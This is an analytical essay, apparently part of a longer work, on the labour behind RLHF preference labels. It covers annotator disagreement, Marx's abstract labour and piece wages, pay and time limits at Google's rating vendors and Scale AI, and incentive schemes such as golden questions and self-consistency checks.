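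Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The final label therefore marks the second answer as better, with no record that two of the five annotators preferred the first.

This filter also makes the dataset's agreement score hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives partial credit for near misses. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, James (2026) warns that scores on different measures are not always comparable. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement converts to a plain kappa of 0.45 if the two options are equally likely, but the two scores don't show that annotators had become twice as consistent by 2025. If five people each toss a coin, at least three get the same result, so on a two-way choice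 NVIDIA's filter would produce perfect agreement from random answers. The effect is less extreme on the six-point scale, but the 0.89 was still measured on annotators chosen partly because they agreed.

The two vendors' labels also differed in strength. Scale's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often called it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to be decisive, though the prompts given to Translated may have produced answers closer in quality.

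The difference carried over to the reward models. A model that NVIDIA trained on Scale's labels picked the better of two concise answers 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse answer was long. For a model trained on Translated's labels, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Pooling all the labels as if they were interchangeable produced a worse model, which scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 79.9% and 82.4% for the separate models. The vendors worked on different prompts in different languages, so these results don't prove that either trained its annotators badly.

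### Is a reward score abstract labour?

Abstract labour is labour counted only as a quantity, regardless of who did it, and at first sight a reward model treats judgement in much the same way. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues used to fit InstructGPT's reward model includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not who ranked them or why. The contractors also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the formula uses none of those ratings. OpenAI encouraged them to record ties, which the researchers then dropped. Anthropic likewise gave every comparison equal weight. This leaves only a difference in score between two answers, on a scale common to all annotators.

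But that difference does not measure labour, because a choice that took ten minutes has the same weight as one that took ten seconds. The reward model therefore leaves out, among other things, the working time that Marx counts.

The two kinds of abstraction also happen in different ways. In Marx's account, people equate their different kinds of labour by exchanging the products, whether they mean to or not. An engineer chooses a reward model's formula and could pick another after the company has bought the labels, without paying the vendor more. The statistical method, rather than the sale, directly causes the averaging, since developers can fit the same formula to volunteers' comparisons, which nobody sold.

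The sale matters more at an earlier stage, when the buyer decides which data to pay for. Suppose 73% of labels on a pair favour answer A. The annotators may all be unsure, each choosing A about 73% of the time, or 73% of them may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The reward model learns the same score difference in both cases, and the agreement rate between annotators is also the same. A developer can therefore distinguish indecision from a settled division only by asking the same people again or following each annotator across many similar pairs. OpenAI's decision to buy mostly single labels saved money but lost some of this information. Prediction 3 is therefore right about the result, but the market contributed mainly by making evidence of disagreement expensive.

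OpenAI tested how interchangeable its contractors were by dividing them into five groups, training reward models on four of the groups, and testing the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The 2.8-point drop is small for a buyer who wants a single score. But all five groups had passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the result provides little evidence of how well they represented anyone else.

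### Discipline or a common standard?

In *Discipline and Label*, Andrew Smart and colleagues object to the assumption that annotators are "interchangeable units of human computation". In their account, whoever pays for the labels also decides what the categories mean. Annotators, many of them in poorer countries, apply those categories to material from richer countries and have little chance to question the definitions. Because they need the work, they guess what the client wants. The label combines the annotator's view, any misunderstanding across cultures and the guess about the client, and nobody can separate the three afterwards.

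InstructGPT fits part of this description. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among survey respondents, and OpenAI wrote the rules and selected contractors for agreement with its staff. But the contractors could ask the researchers questions, and all 19 respondents said the instructions were clear. The evaluation instructions told them not to assume that "football" meant the American game. Smart and colleagues would probably reply that the client still has the final say, even if it is considerate.

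The case for discipline is that people often disagree because they are answering different questions. In OpenAI's work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When others judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This second group could agree more often without sharing more values, because they knew which value they were judging.

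A codebook can have a similar effect. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted texts from Anthropic's 2022 data by the main human value they expressed, such as knowledge, justice or well-being. After several rounds of discussion, five researchers from four countries independently labelled the same 200 texts and reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Without shared definitions, one researcher might easily have labelled a text "well-being" and another labelled it "empathy".

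None of this shows that the agreed answer is right. Discussion can spread a mistake, and agreement rises when annotators share a shortcut. Annotators can also follow their instructions and still produce labels that are wrong for another purpose. For its programming labels, NVIDIA asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on those labels did poorly on the programming parts of two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the benchmarks reward correctness alone.

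Smart and colleagues discuss a case in which better information reduced bias in annotators' ratings more than stricter rules could have. Earlier research found that annotators tended to rate Black American English as more toxic than other speech. Because annotators shared this error, averaging their ratings would have preserved it. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a text resembled Black American English, the bias disappeared. The annotators may have understood the text better, or they may have been trying not to look racist, in which case they were again giving the answer they thought the client wanted.

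### When annotators are meant to be interchangeable

Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that whether this kind of discipline is a fault depends on the annotators' role. They can extend the designers' own judgement, or give the designers evidence they don't already have. They can also act as authorities who, because they represent the public, have some right to decide how the system should behave, even if the designers disagree.

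Coyne classes InstructGPT mainly as extension. In that role annotators should be interchangeable, and it makes sense to select those who agree with the researchers and to treat disagreement as noise. He finds OpenAI's selection process inconsistent. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, seeking knowledge that its researchers lacked, but its other tests favoured people who judged as the researchers did.

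He classifies Anthropic's 2022 work under evidence, but whether to combine annotators' judgements depends on what they are evidence of. Combining many judgements about whether a medicine's stated dose is correct is sensible as long as most annotators are better than chance and they don't all make the same mistake. But if the question is whether people find a song's lyrics offensive, the developer needs to know how opinion is divided, and reducing a 60–40 split to a majority verdict discards that information.

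Annotators with authority must be a representative sample, and a company that removes people for disagreeing takes that authority away. The company may still decide by majority vote, as a legislature does. Coyne would give annotators this role only on questions such as whether a chatbot should take a side in a political controversy. OpenAI's 40 contractors could not have filled it, and neither could Anthropic's crowdworkers, about 20 of whom produced 80% of the data.

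By this test, NVIDIA's filter is appropriate for some comparisons but not for others. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with wide disagreement because the task was probably too subjective or because annotators had missed something. The buyer is right to remove disagreement that comes from annotators' errors, but when the task is subjective, the filter may discard the most useful information the annotators provided.

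How much this matters depends on the prompts. About 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content, and about 7% involved sensitive content. On most of the others, extension was probably a reasonable choice, though tastes in length and tone affect how people judge nearly every answer.

### Keeping annotators' views apart

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, and describes two methods that preserve disagreement. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 and applied to toxic online comments, predicts what each annotator in the dataset would say. The developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. The developer could see both the 60 annotators who want short explanations and the 40 who want thorough ones, and choose how much weight to give each group. The second method, from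 Ramesh and colleagues in 2024, gives priority during training to the groups whose preferences the model currently fits worst.

Both require a record of who gave each label, or at least of which group that person belongs to. Jury learning also requires enough labels from each person to model their judgements. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts, an average of about 800 each, which would have been a good start on such a model. The comparisons in NVIDIA's release come to only about 19 to 32 judgements per annotator before filtering. A large workforce brings in more views but leaves much less information about any one person's.

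Gordon and colleagues found that taking proper account of minority groups' labels lowered their classifier's measured performance, because no single verdict can satisfy people who disagree. A buyer who judges a dataset by how well a model predicts the average label will therefore rate the more faithful method as worse, which makes it harder to sell.

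## Google's raters and Scale AI's taskers: time limits and pay by the task

InstructGPT's 40 contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a chat room. A vendor with thousands of annotators can't supervise them that closely, and one alternative is to pay them for each finished task. Marx wrote a chapter of *Capital* about this kind of pay, which he called piece wages, and thought it made much of the supervision in a workshop unnecessary.

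### What piece wages can check

Marx writes that a worker on piece wages gets the full price only if the product is of "average perfection". His footnotes give the example of a cotton spinner, who receives a weight of cotton and has to return yarn of a set weight and fineness by a set time. If the yarn is poor, the spinner bears the loss, and if there is too little of it, the employer hires someone else. The employer doesn't have to watch the spinner work, because the yarn can be weighed and inspected afterwards.

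Employers still based piece rates on time. London tailoring workshops might call a waistcoat "an hour" and pay sixpence for it, because experience showed roughly what a tailor could make in an hour. When fashions changed, master and tailor argued over how many hours a new garment should count as.

Employers could also cut the rate as work sped up. In Marx's example, a worker makes 24 pieces in a 12-hour day at 1½ pence each and earns three shillings. When output doubles to 48 pieces, the rate drops to ¾ of a penny, and the worker still earns three shillings. Marx called piece wages the "most fruitful source of reductions of wages". He added that they let middlemen profit from the difference between what the capitalist paid and what the worker received. He also quoted an 1865 complaint from Brussels that printing shops took on more people than they had work for, since under piece wages employers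 did not pay for idle hours.

Unlike yarn, a preference label can't be inspected for the quality of the work behind it. The annotator's choice of A is recorded the same way whether they read both answers twice or glanced at their length. If a vendor pays $2 for a comparison that takes eight minutes to do properly, a careful annotator earns $15 an hour. An annotator who skims both answers in two minutes earns $60 an hour and submits a label that looks the same.

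Golden questions do little to catch skimming, because a person who skims usually gets the clear ones right. Skimming mainly causes errors on long or subtle comparisons, where a good-looking answer may contain a mistake several paragraphs in. Developers most need careful readers for these comparisons.

A time limit makes haste even harder to detect because it applies to everyone. A vendor can find one hurried annotator by comparing their labels with other people's. If everyone hurries, they may agree as often as before, or more often, because they are all judging by the same obvious features. A drop in agreement wouldn't prove haste either. James notes that low agreement can also come from vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task, and treats agreement as a context-dependent indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

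### Who answered the union survey

Much of what follows about working conditions comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced on 30 September 2025. The union organises workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at its contractors. TechEquity campaigns on labour standards in the technology industry.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. Their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* was open to adults in the United States who had done data work for AI, including content moderation, in the previous six months. On the form, they told respondents that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power".

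People who had a grievance, or who already knew the union, were therefore more likely to see the survey and finish it. Nobody knows how the respondents differ from the people who never saw the link or chose not to answer, so the usual margin of error for a random sample of 160, about eight percentage points, doesn't apply. The sample also mixes content moderators, writers and search raters with people who compare chatbot answers, and it excludes everyone outside the United States. Some of the published numbers conflict, with independent contractors making up 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another.

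The survey can still establish that a practice exists at particular vendors, though not what share of annotators it affects. The interviews describe how the practice works for the people subject to it.

### Google's raters

Google buys ratings from many firms. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, links it to 15 vendors. One of them, GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employed about 1,400 people on a Google contract in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). These workers are known as raters. Some compare two sets of search results, while others grade and rewrite answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

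GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour. Its "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through staffing agencies got about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agency took its cut, an arrangement that closely matches Marx's description of the middleman. A rater at another vendor, Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company paid $12 to $14 an hour. Median pay in the survey, across all vendors, was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

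Pay has risen as well as fallen. Some of Google's search raters earned as little as $10 an hour until 2023, when a union campaign raised their pay to $14. That year, Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarised a Bloomberg report that people reviewing Bard, Gemini's predecessor, earned as little as $14 an hour.

The hourly rate excludes much of the time the job takes. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid when there was nothing to do. Someone on the median wage and hours earns $435 a week, but eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the real rate to about $11.75 an hour, less than the $13.75 minimum wage that the Telus rater cited for his home state of Missouri. Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents, and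 the tests that qualified them for a project were unpaid for 53%. The Brussels printers complained of the same arrangement, in which workers bear the cost of the employer's spare capacity.

Google usually answers that it isn't the raters' employer. NPR (2023) reported that raters could not work more than 29 hours a week and so did not qualify for health care or sick leave. Google replied that its suppliers "manage all employment terms for the raters". In September 2025, after GlobalLogic laid off raters, Business Standard (2025) carried a similar reply, in which Google added that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

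Time limits affect the ratings more directly. In 2023 OSNews quoted Bloomberg's finding that raters could have as little as three minutes to check an answer, on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. By 2025, 69% of the union survey's respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, much as the London tailors had to make a waistcoat in an hour. More than half of them thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

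A Telus rater described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A rater who took ten minutes was still paid for five, which cut a $14 rate to $7. A rater for the subcontractor Digitive recalled the man in charge of rating projects for Google telling people at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because they had not yet won the project.

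When the time limit is too short, raters can protect the data only by skipping the task or passing it to someone else. More than 60% of respondents did so at least occasionally for this reason, and a third did so often every week. This improves the ratings if someone with more time or knowledge then picks up the task.

In December 2024 Google reportedly narrowed raters' option to skip prompts. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, GlobalLogic's raters had previously been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful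 material that required a special consent form.

Google answered that raters also judge style and format, which requires no expertise in the subject. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, Google uses these ratings to test Gemini, and a bad rating would mislead Google about Gemini's quality without training Gemini to be worse.

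The defence is reasonable as long as whoever uses the ratings also reads the notes. A layperson's view of the layout of a medical answer is useful, but misleading once it goes into an overall score alongside a doctor's. Aggregating ratings doesn't remove the problem, because laypeople who can't assess a dose are all likely to be impressed by the same confident tone.

Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators had to be 97% accurate but were no longer allowed to ask one another too many questions. OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed, so limiting questions makes it harder to use one of the better ways of settling hard cases. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article.

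### Scale AI's taskers

Scale AI recruits annotators, whom it calls taskers or contributors, through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Steve McKinney, a former tasker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his allegation that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment once a project ran past its time limit. Chloe Agape, who had worked for Scale in New York, made a similar claim in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. She also alleged that the software tracking her hours ignored meetings and phone calls.

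AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes reduced pay for time beyond the limit. A former Outlier annotator told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects a task expired when its maximum time ran out, often after an hour, and the annotator received no pay for it. On one project, annotators had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed.

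If pay stops at the limit, an annotator who needs more time can submit and keep the money or continue unpaid. If the task itself expires, an annotator still reading at minute 55 is about to lose the whole hour's pay, so it is sensible to submit whatever is on the screen. In either case, the vendor receives a label on time and cannot tell that the last third of the text went unread.

Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that current and former contractors described pay cuts, less work and long unpaid introductions to new projects after Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale in June 2025. McKinney alleged that Scale moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, adds a parallel to the Brussels printers. It recounts that journalists at Africa Uncensored found thousands of well-qualified recruits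 had waited months for work while others did the tasks for minimal pay.

Scale settled the legal claims without a ruling. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account by a law firm that represents workers, explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, including that the worker is free of its control and that the work lies outside its usual business. Scale's business is labelled data, so it would have struggled to prove the latter. It agreed to pay $12.5 million, without admitting liability, to people who had worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The federal Department of Labor had dropped its own investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the day that Agape sued.

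Scale told Gazetteer SF that feedback from contributors is "overwhelmingly positive" and that its teams work to ensure fair pay. The settlement is evidence that Scale preferred paying to going to trial, but it is not evidence that Scale docked anyone's pay, because no court has tested the allegations.

McKinney's complaint also describes software that took periodic screenshots of taskers' computers. Google's vendors time each task, and Telus scores its raters every week on quality control tasks. This combination of pay for output and close monitoring counts against Marx, who expected piece wages to make supervision largely unnecessary. But his own reasoning explains the monitoring, since the form of pay can replace the overseer only where the employer can inspect the product.

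The monitoring did not keep out bad work. In June 2025 Inc. magazine used internal documents to report on "Bulba Experts", a Scale project that helped train Google's AI. According to Landymore's account in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the project with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. They submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT, according to the documents, a problem that is not confined to Scale. The project required advanced degrees, but a former manager said nobody checked them. Some people Scale caught disguised their location and came back.

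"People made so much money," one former contributor told Inc. That fits the hidden-effort explanation better than the one based on dependence, since it doesn't sound like desperation. Some people found they could get paid without doing the work, and did so.

Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and Scale's statement is about what it delivered. Nobody could tell how much spam reached Google without examining the delivered batches.

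Scale's detection methods were rough. Supervisors ran submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that guesses whether a chatbot wrote a text, and memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Venezuela. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which Scale had marked contractors as "low quality" or "cheating", and other files that named people it had "mistakenly banned". People on this project mostly wrote text, in which a reviewer can at least recognise gibberish. Carelessness is harder to detect when annotators choose between A and B, because a careless choice looks like any other.

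### What careless labels do to a reward model

Spam and haste can damage a reward model in different ways. Suppose an annotator compares a short, correct answer with a long one that contains a mistake, and that 73% of careful annotators would pick the short one. Now let 40% of the labels come from people who are not careful. In one case they click at random. In another they have run out of time and pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The formula that converts choices into scores then gives these results:

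| The other 40% of labels | Share choosing the short answer | Lead of the short answer in score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 73% | 0.99 |
| Random clicks | 64% | 0.57 |
| Always the longer answer | 44% | −0.25 |

Random clicking nearly halves the right answer's lead, but that answer is still chosen more often, and a developer can compensate by buying more labels. Hurried annotators choose the wrong answer more often, and more labels of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in it. A developer should therefore worry more about honest annotators who have only five minutes than about a fair number of spammers.

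That calculation assumes that hurried people favour long answers. They might instead lose patience with long answers or make more random mistakes, in which case the damage would be smaller. The accounts from Google's vendors and from Scale don't settle this, because they consist of testimony, court filings and leaked documents, and none of them compares labels that people made with more and less time.

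To find out, a vendor would have to give the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, one with five minutes per comparison and the other with ten. It could plant a factual error deep in one of the answers to measure accuracy and not just agreement. About 1,100 labels from each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, or somewhat more if each person supplied many labels. At GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour, the annotators' time would cost around $4,400, under 1% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smallish data contract.

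The same design would work for pay and fatigue. Researchers could vary the hourly rate while keeping the time fixed, or show the same pair to some people early in a shift and to others late. They would need to vary one condition at a time. By offering a bonus for accurate answers, for example, they could test whether people are holding back effort, but they would learn little about what those people could do with another five minutes.

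### How predictions 1, 2 and 4 fare

The evidence moderately supports Prediction 1, that pay falls where annotators are easily replaced. Wages are low for work that often calls for a degree, and they differ widely between countries. Fraizer cites a 2023 Time investigation that found OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. GlobalLogic pays its raters in the United States, some of whom do similar work, at least $16 an hour.

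Other evidence fits the prediction less well. GlobalLogic pays people with higher degrees more for the same job. In the union survey, independent contractors, who have the fewest protections and should be the easiest to replace, reported a median of $20.50 an hour, against $14.60 for part-time employees. Only 21 contractors gave a wage, and the higher rate may partly make up for unpaid training and missing benefits. Scale's reported pay cuts came as Google and OpenAI were pausing their work with the company, so a drop in demand explains the cuts at least as well as a surplus of annotators does. A proper test would follow the rate for a single kind of task as the number of people able to do it grew.

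Prediction 2, that vendors squeeze the time spent on each judgement, is much better supported. Annotators at several vendors describe limits that they could not meet without rushing, and two lawsuits make similar claims about what happened to people who exceeded them. At the Digitive meeting, a vendor promised speed to win a contract, which suggests how this pressure arises. It is less clear that limits have tightened over the years, because the three-minute deadlines of 2023 and the five-minute deadlines of 2025 applied to different tasks. Pay by the task also does not always lead to haste, since Snorkel's reviewers on the Marlin project sent work back even though that made the tasks take longer.

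But the prediction is only about time. More than half of the annotators with time targets thought their accuracy suffered, but nobody measured it. They are in a good position to know, though they would also benefit from longer time limits.

Prediction 4, that annotators who can't afford to lose work give the expected answer, is untested, but the conditions for it are present. Of the survey's respondents, 45% had no other job and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. Some said a disability or long illness kept them from working outside the home. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Esping-Andersen would class these as benefits for people who can prove need, and they leave a person little freedom to turn down work.

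Raters also had reason to think that speaking up was risky. Fortune (2025) reported that the Alphabet Workers Union had complained about a GlobalLogic policy restricting workplace chat. The company introduced the policy soon after Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, circulated a survey about pay, and then fired him. But his dispute was about pay and conditions, and raters who keep quiet about wages may still rate answers honestly.

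The closest to direct evidence comes from the former Outlier annotator, a business expert. A reviewer without that expertise marked down one of the annotator's responses. Instead of dealing with appeals, managers often advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. This gives annotators a strong reason to guess what reviewers like, though it is unclear from the account whether this annotator did so.

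Another difficulty is that the prediction assumes annotators know which answer is expected. Half of the survey's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. The timer was the one expectation nobody could miss. People afraid of losing their work may therefore conform mainly by being quick, which would make prediction 4 hard to distinguish from prediction 2. A vendor could separate the two by removing the timer for everyone, guaranteeing a random half of its annotators a month's work whatever their scores, and checking whether that half disagreed with the reviewers more often.

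## A bonus experiment on Prolific: paying for unseen effort

Contributors to Scale's Bulba Experts project sent in gibberish because it paid as well as real work and took less time. Economists usually analyse this with the principal-agent model, in which a buyer (the principal) pays someone else (the agent) for work the buyer cannot watch. This hidden-effort explanation is the main rival to the Marxist explanation of bad labels, and it does not involve poverty or alienation.

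Economists call the problem moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines it as involving a costly action that others observe only imperfectly, and distinguishes it from adverse selection, in which the buyer does not know what kind of person it is dealing with. A doctor who skims a medical answer is an example of moral hazard, and an annotator who invents a medical degree is one of adverse selection. The usual remedy for moral hazard is a contract that ties pay to results. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that work on the theory of such contracts won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics.

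### Effort as a number

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to preference labels. It describes each annotator by an effort level, θ, between 0 and 1, which the annotator knows but the company does not. In one version, an annotator with θ = 0.6 judges 60% of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. In another, θ multiplies the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so choices become more random as effort falls.

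The company first announces how it will pay. The annotator then either turns the offer down or picks the effort level that best balances pay against trouble. Liu and colleagues assume that each increase in care is more trouble than the last, so going from 95% careful to 96% is more trouble than going from 50% to 51%.

The contract has a base payment and a bonus for passing a test on golden questions. These questions are meant to check the quality of labels, as weighing checked the cotton spinner's yarn. Suppose the test has two questions and the bonus is worth half the base payment. Someone who guesses will get both right 25% of the time, while a careful reader who gets each right 95% of the time will pass about 90% of the time. Careful reading therefore raises expected pay by about a third of the base payment. Annotators who think this increase is worth the extra work will read carefully,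 and the others will guess.

For this to work, golden questions need answers that careful people agree on. If careful people split evenly over a question, a wrong answer isn't evidence of low effort. Golden questions must also look like all the others, because annotators who can spot them will save their effort for those. Liu and colleagues suggest taking the pairs about which an existing reward model is most certain and having experts remove the bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

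### Why more checking helps slowly

Annotators in the model dislike risk, and even a careful one may fail the test by bad luck, so the company has to pay a little more to make the offer worth accepting. This is one reason the company does worse than it would if it could see effort directly. More golden questions make such failures rarer and reduce the shortfall.

Annotators adjust their effort to the test. When more questions make it more precise, they can ease off to just above the pass mark with little danger of losing the bonus. The company can raise the mark to restore the effort it wants, but annotators will still settle close to it, where the test is most likely to misjudge them. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. If effort were fixed, the risk of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially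 as n grew.

At that rate, going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half. Under an exponential rate, the same increase would cut a 10% shortfall to 0.01%. Checking is therefore worth paying for, but it gives the buyer much less control than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

### Ninety people, nine comparisons

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person chose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions, and everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both right.

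Half the participants got two golden questions that looked like the seven ordinary comparisons. The other 45 got the same two questions with an added sentence that announced an attention check and said which answer to select. Survey designers often use such checks, but participants can easily spot them. The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven ordinary comparisons, which they had chosen because a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability of at least 90%.

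| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed were more accurate in both groups, and the gap was wider for the disguised questions, as the theory predicts. But the differences are small, since 11.1 points on seven comparisons is about three-quarters of one answer. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with 45 people in each group, chance alone would typically move that difference by about five points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that disguised questions are better at sorting annotators.

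The experiment did not test whether the bonus made anybody more careful. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so there was no comparison group without one. The people who failed may have been lazy, tired, or worse at the task. In economists' terms, the golden questions may have reduced adverse selection, by identifying the better annotators, without reducing moral hazard.

The researchers also picked comparisons with fairly clear answers, whereas careful annotators often disagree about which of two ordinary chatbot answers is better. They used only two golden questions, although their own theory requires dozens. They did not train a reward model on the labels or ask whether participants depended on the money. A short task on Prolific is weak evidence of how people behave when they annotate for a living and could lose the next project.

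### Asking the same person twice

Golden questions are hard to find when people have different tastes, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*. A company could have an expert relabel some of an annotator's comparisons, but a careful annotator may disagree with the expert for good reasons. On three of the four datasets they examined, telling a fully careful annotator from one who is careful only 80% or 90% of the time would take between 100 and 500 checked comparisons. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the checker knows how opinion divides on every pair. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is so much checking that the company might as well hire the experts to annotate.

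Their alternative is to slip some comparisons into the work a second time and see whether the annotator gives the same label. They call this self-consistency monitoring. If δ measures how often careful people waver, the chance of two matching labels is

½ + θ(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.02, an annotator who is always careful will match their own earlier label 99% of the time, compared with 89% for one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons.

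Expert checks are a less efficient way to detect guessing than repeated comparisons. Suppose the expert and the annotator, when careful, each choose the better answer 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of comparisons if the annotator is always careful, and on about 64% if the annotator guesses on a fifth of them. A company would need about 1,900 expert checks to tell the careful annotator from the one who guesses, with a 5% risk of error either way, but only around 60 repeated comparisons.

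*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares a bonus for passing with pay that rises in proportion to the share of consistent labels. Under proportional pay, the company's shortfall shrinks as 1/n, so increasing the number of repeated comparisons from 100 to 400 cuts it by three-quarters. No other contract in the model reduces the shortfall at a faster rate.

Under a self-consistency check, annotators with unusual tastes lose nothing by reporting them, so they have no reason to guess the popular answer. This advantage matters for prediction 4. However, honest annotators can still fail the check if they have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies may depend on task conditions and so may not average out.

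The method's main weakness is that it assumes careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier label every time without reading either answer, and a bonus for consistency would reward them for it.

### Guessing and shortcuts

Random clicks harm a reward model less than a shared habit of picking the longer answer, though even that habit reverses a ranking only if enough annotators share it. In a comparison where the longer answer is worse, 60% of annotators might be careful and choose the better answer 80% of the time. If the other 40% guess, the better answer gets 68% of the labels (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and its lead in the learned score is 0.75, down from 1.39 if all annotators were careful.

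Suppose the other 40% take a shortcut and pick the longer answer 90% of the time. The better answer then gets only 52% of the labels (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). If fewer than about 57% of annotators are careful, the worse answer gets most of the labels.

The last column of the table shows what happens when a chatbot that initially gives the two answers equally often is trained at moderate pressure (λ = 0.1).

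| Annotators | Labels for the better answer | Its lead in score | How often the chatbot gives it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 | Over 99.9% |
| 60% careful, the rest guess | 68% | 0.75 | Over 99.9% |
| 60% careful, the rest take the shortcut | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 50% careful, the rest take the shortcut | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Guessing makes almost no difference to the chatbot, because training enlarges whatever lead the better answers still have. The shortcut harms the chatbot even while the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. Once the ranking reverses, training moves the chatbot away from the answers that careful annotators prefer.

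Careless work therefore weakens a reward model when the mistakes are unrelated to the answers' content. With the guessing in the example, the buyer needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure which answer annotators prefer. Careless work misdirects the model when enough annotators mistakenly favour a feature, such as length, that good answers often lack.

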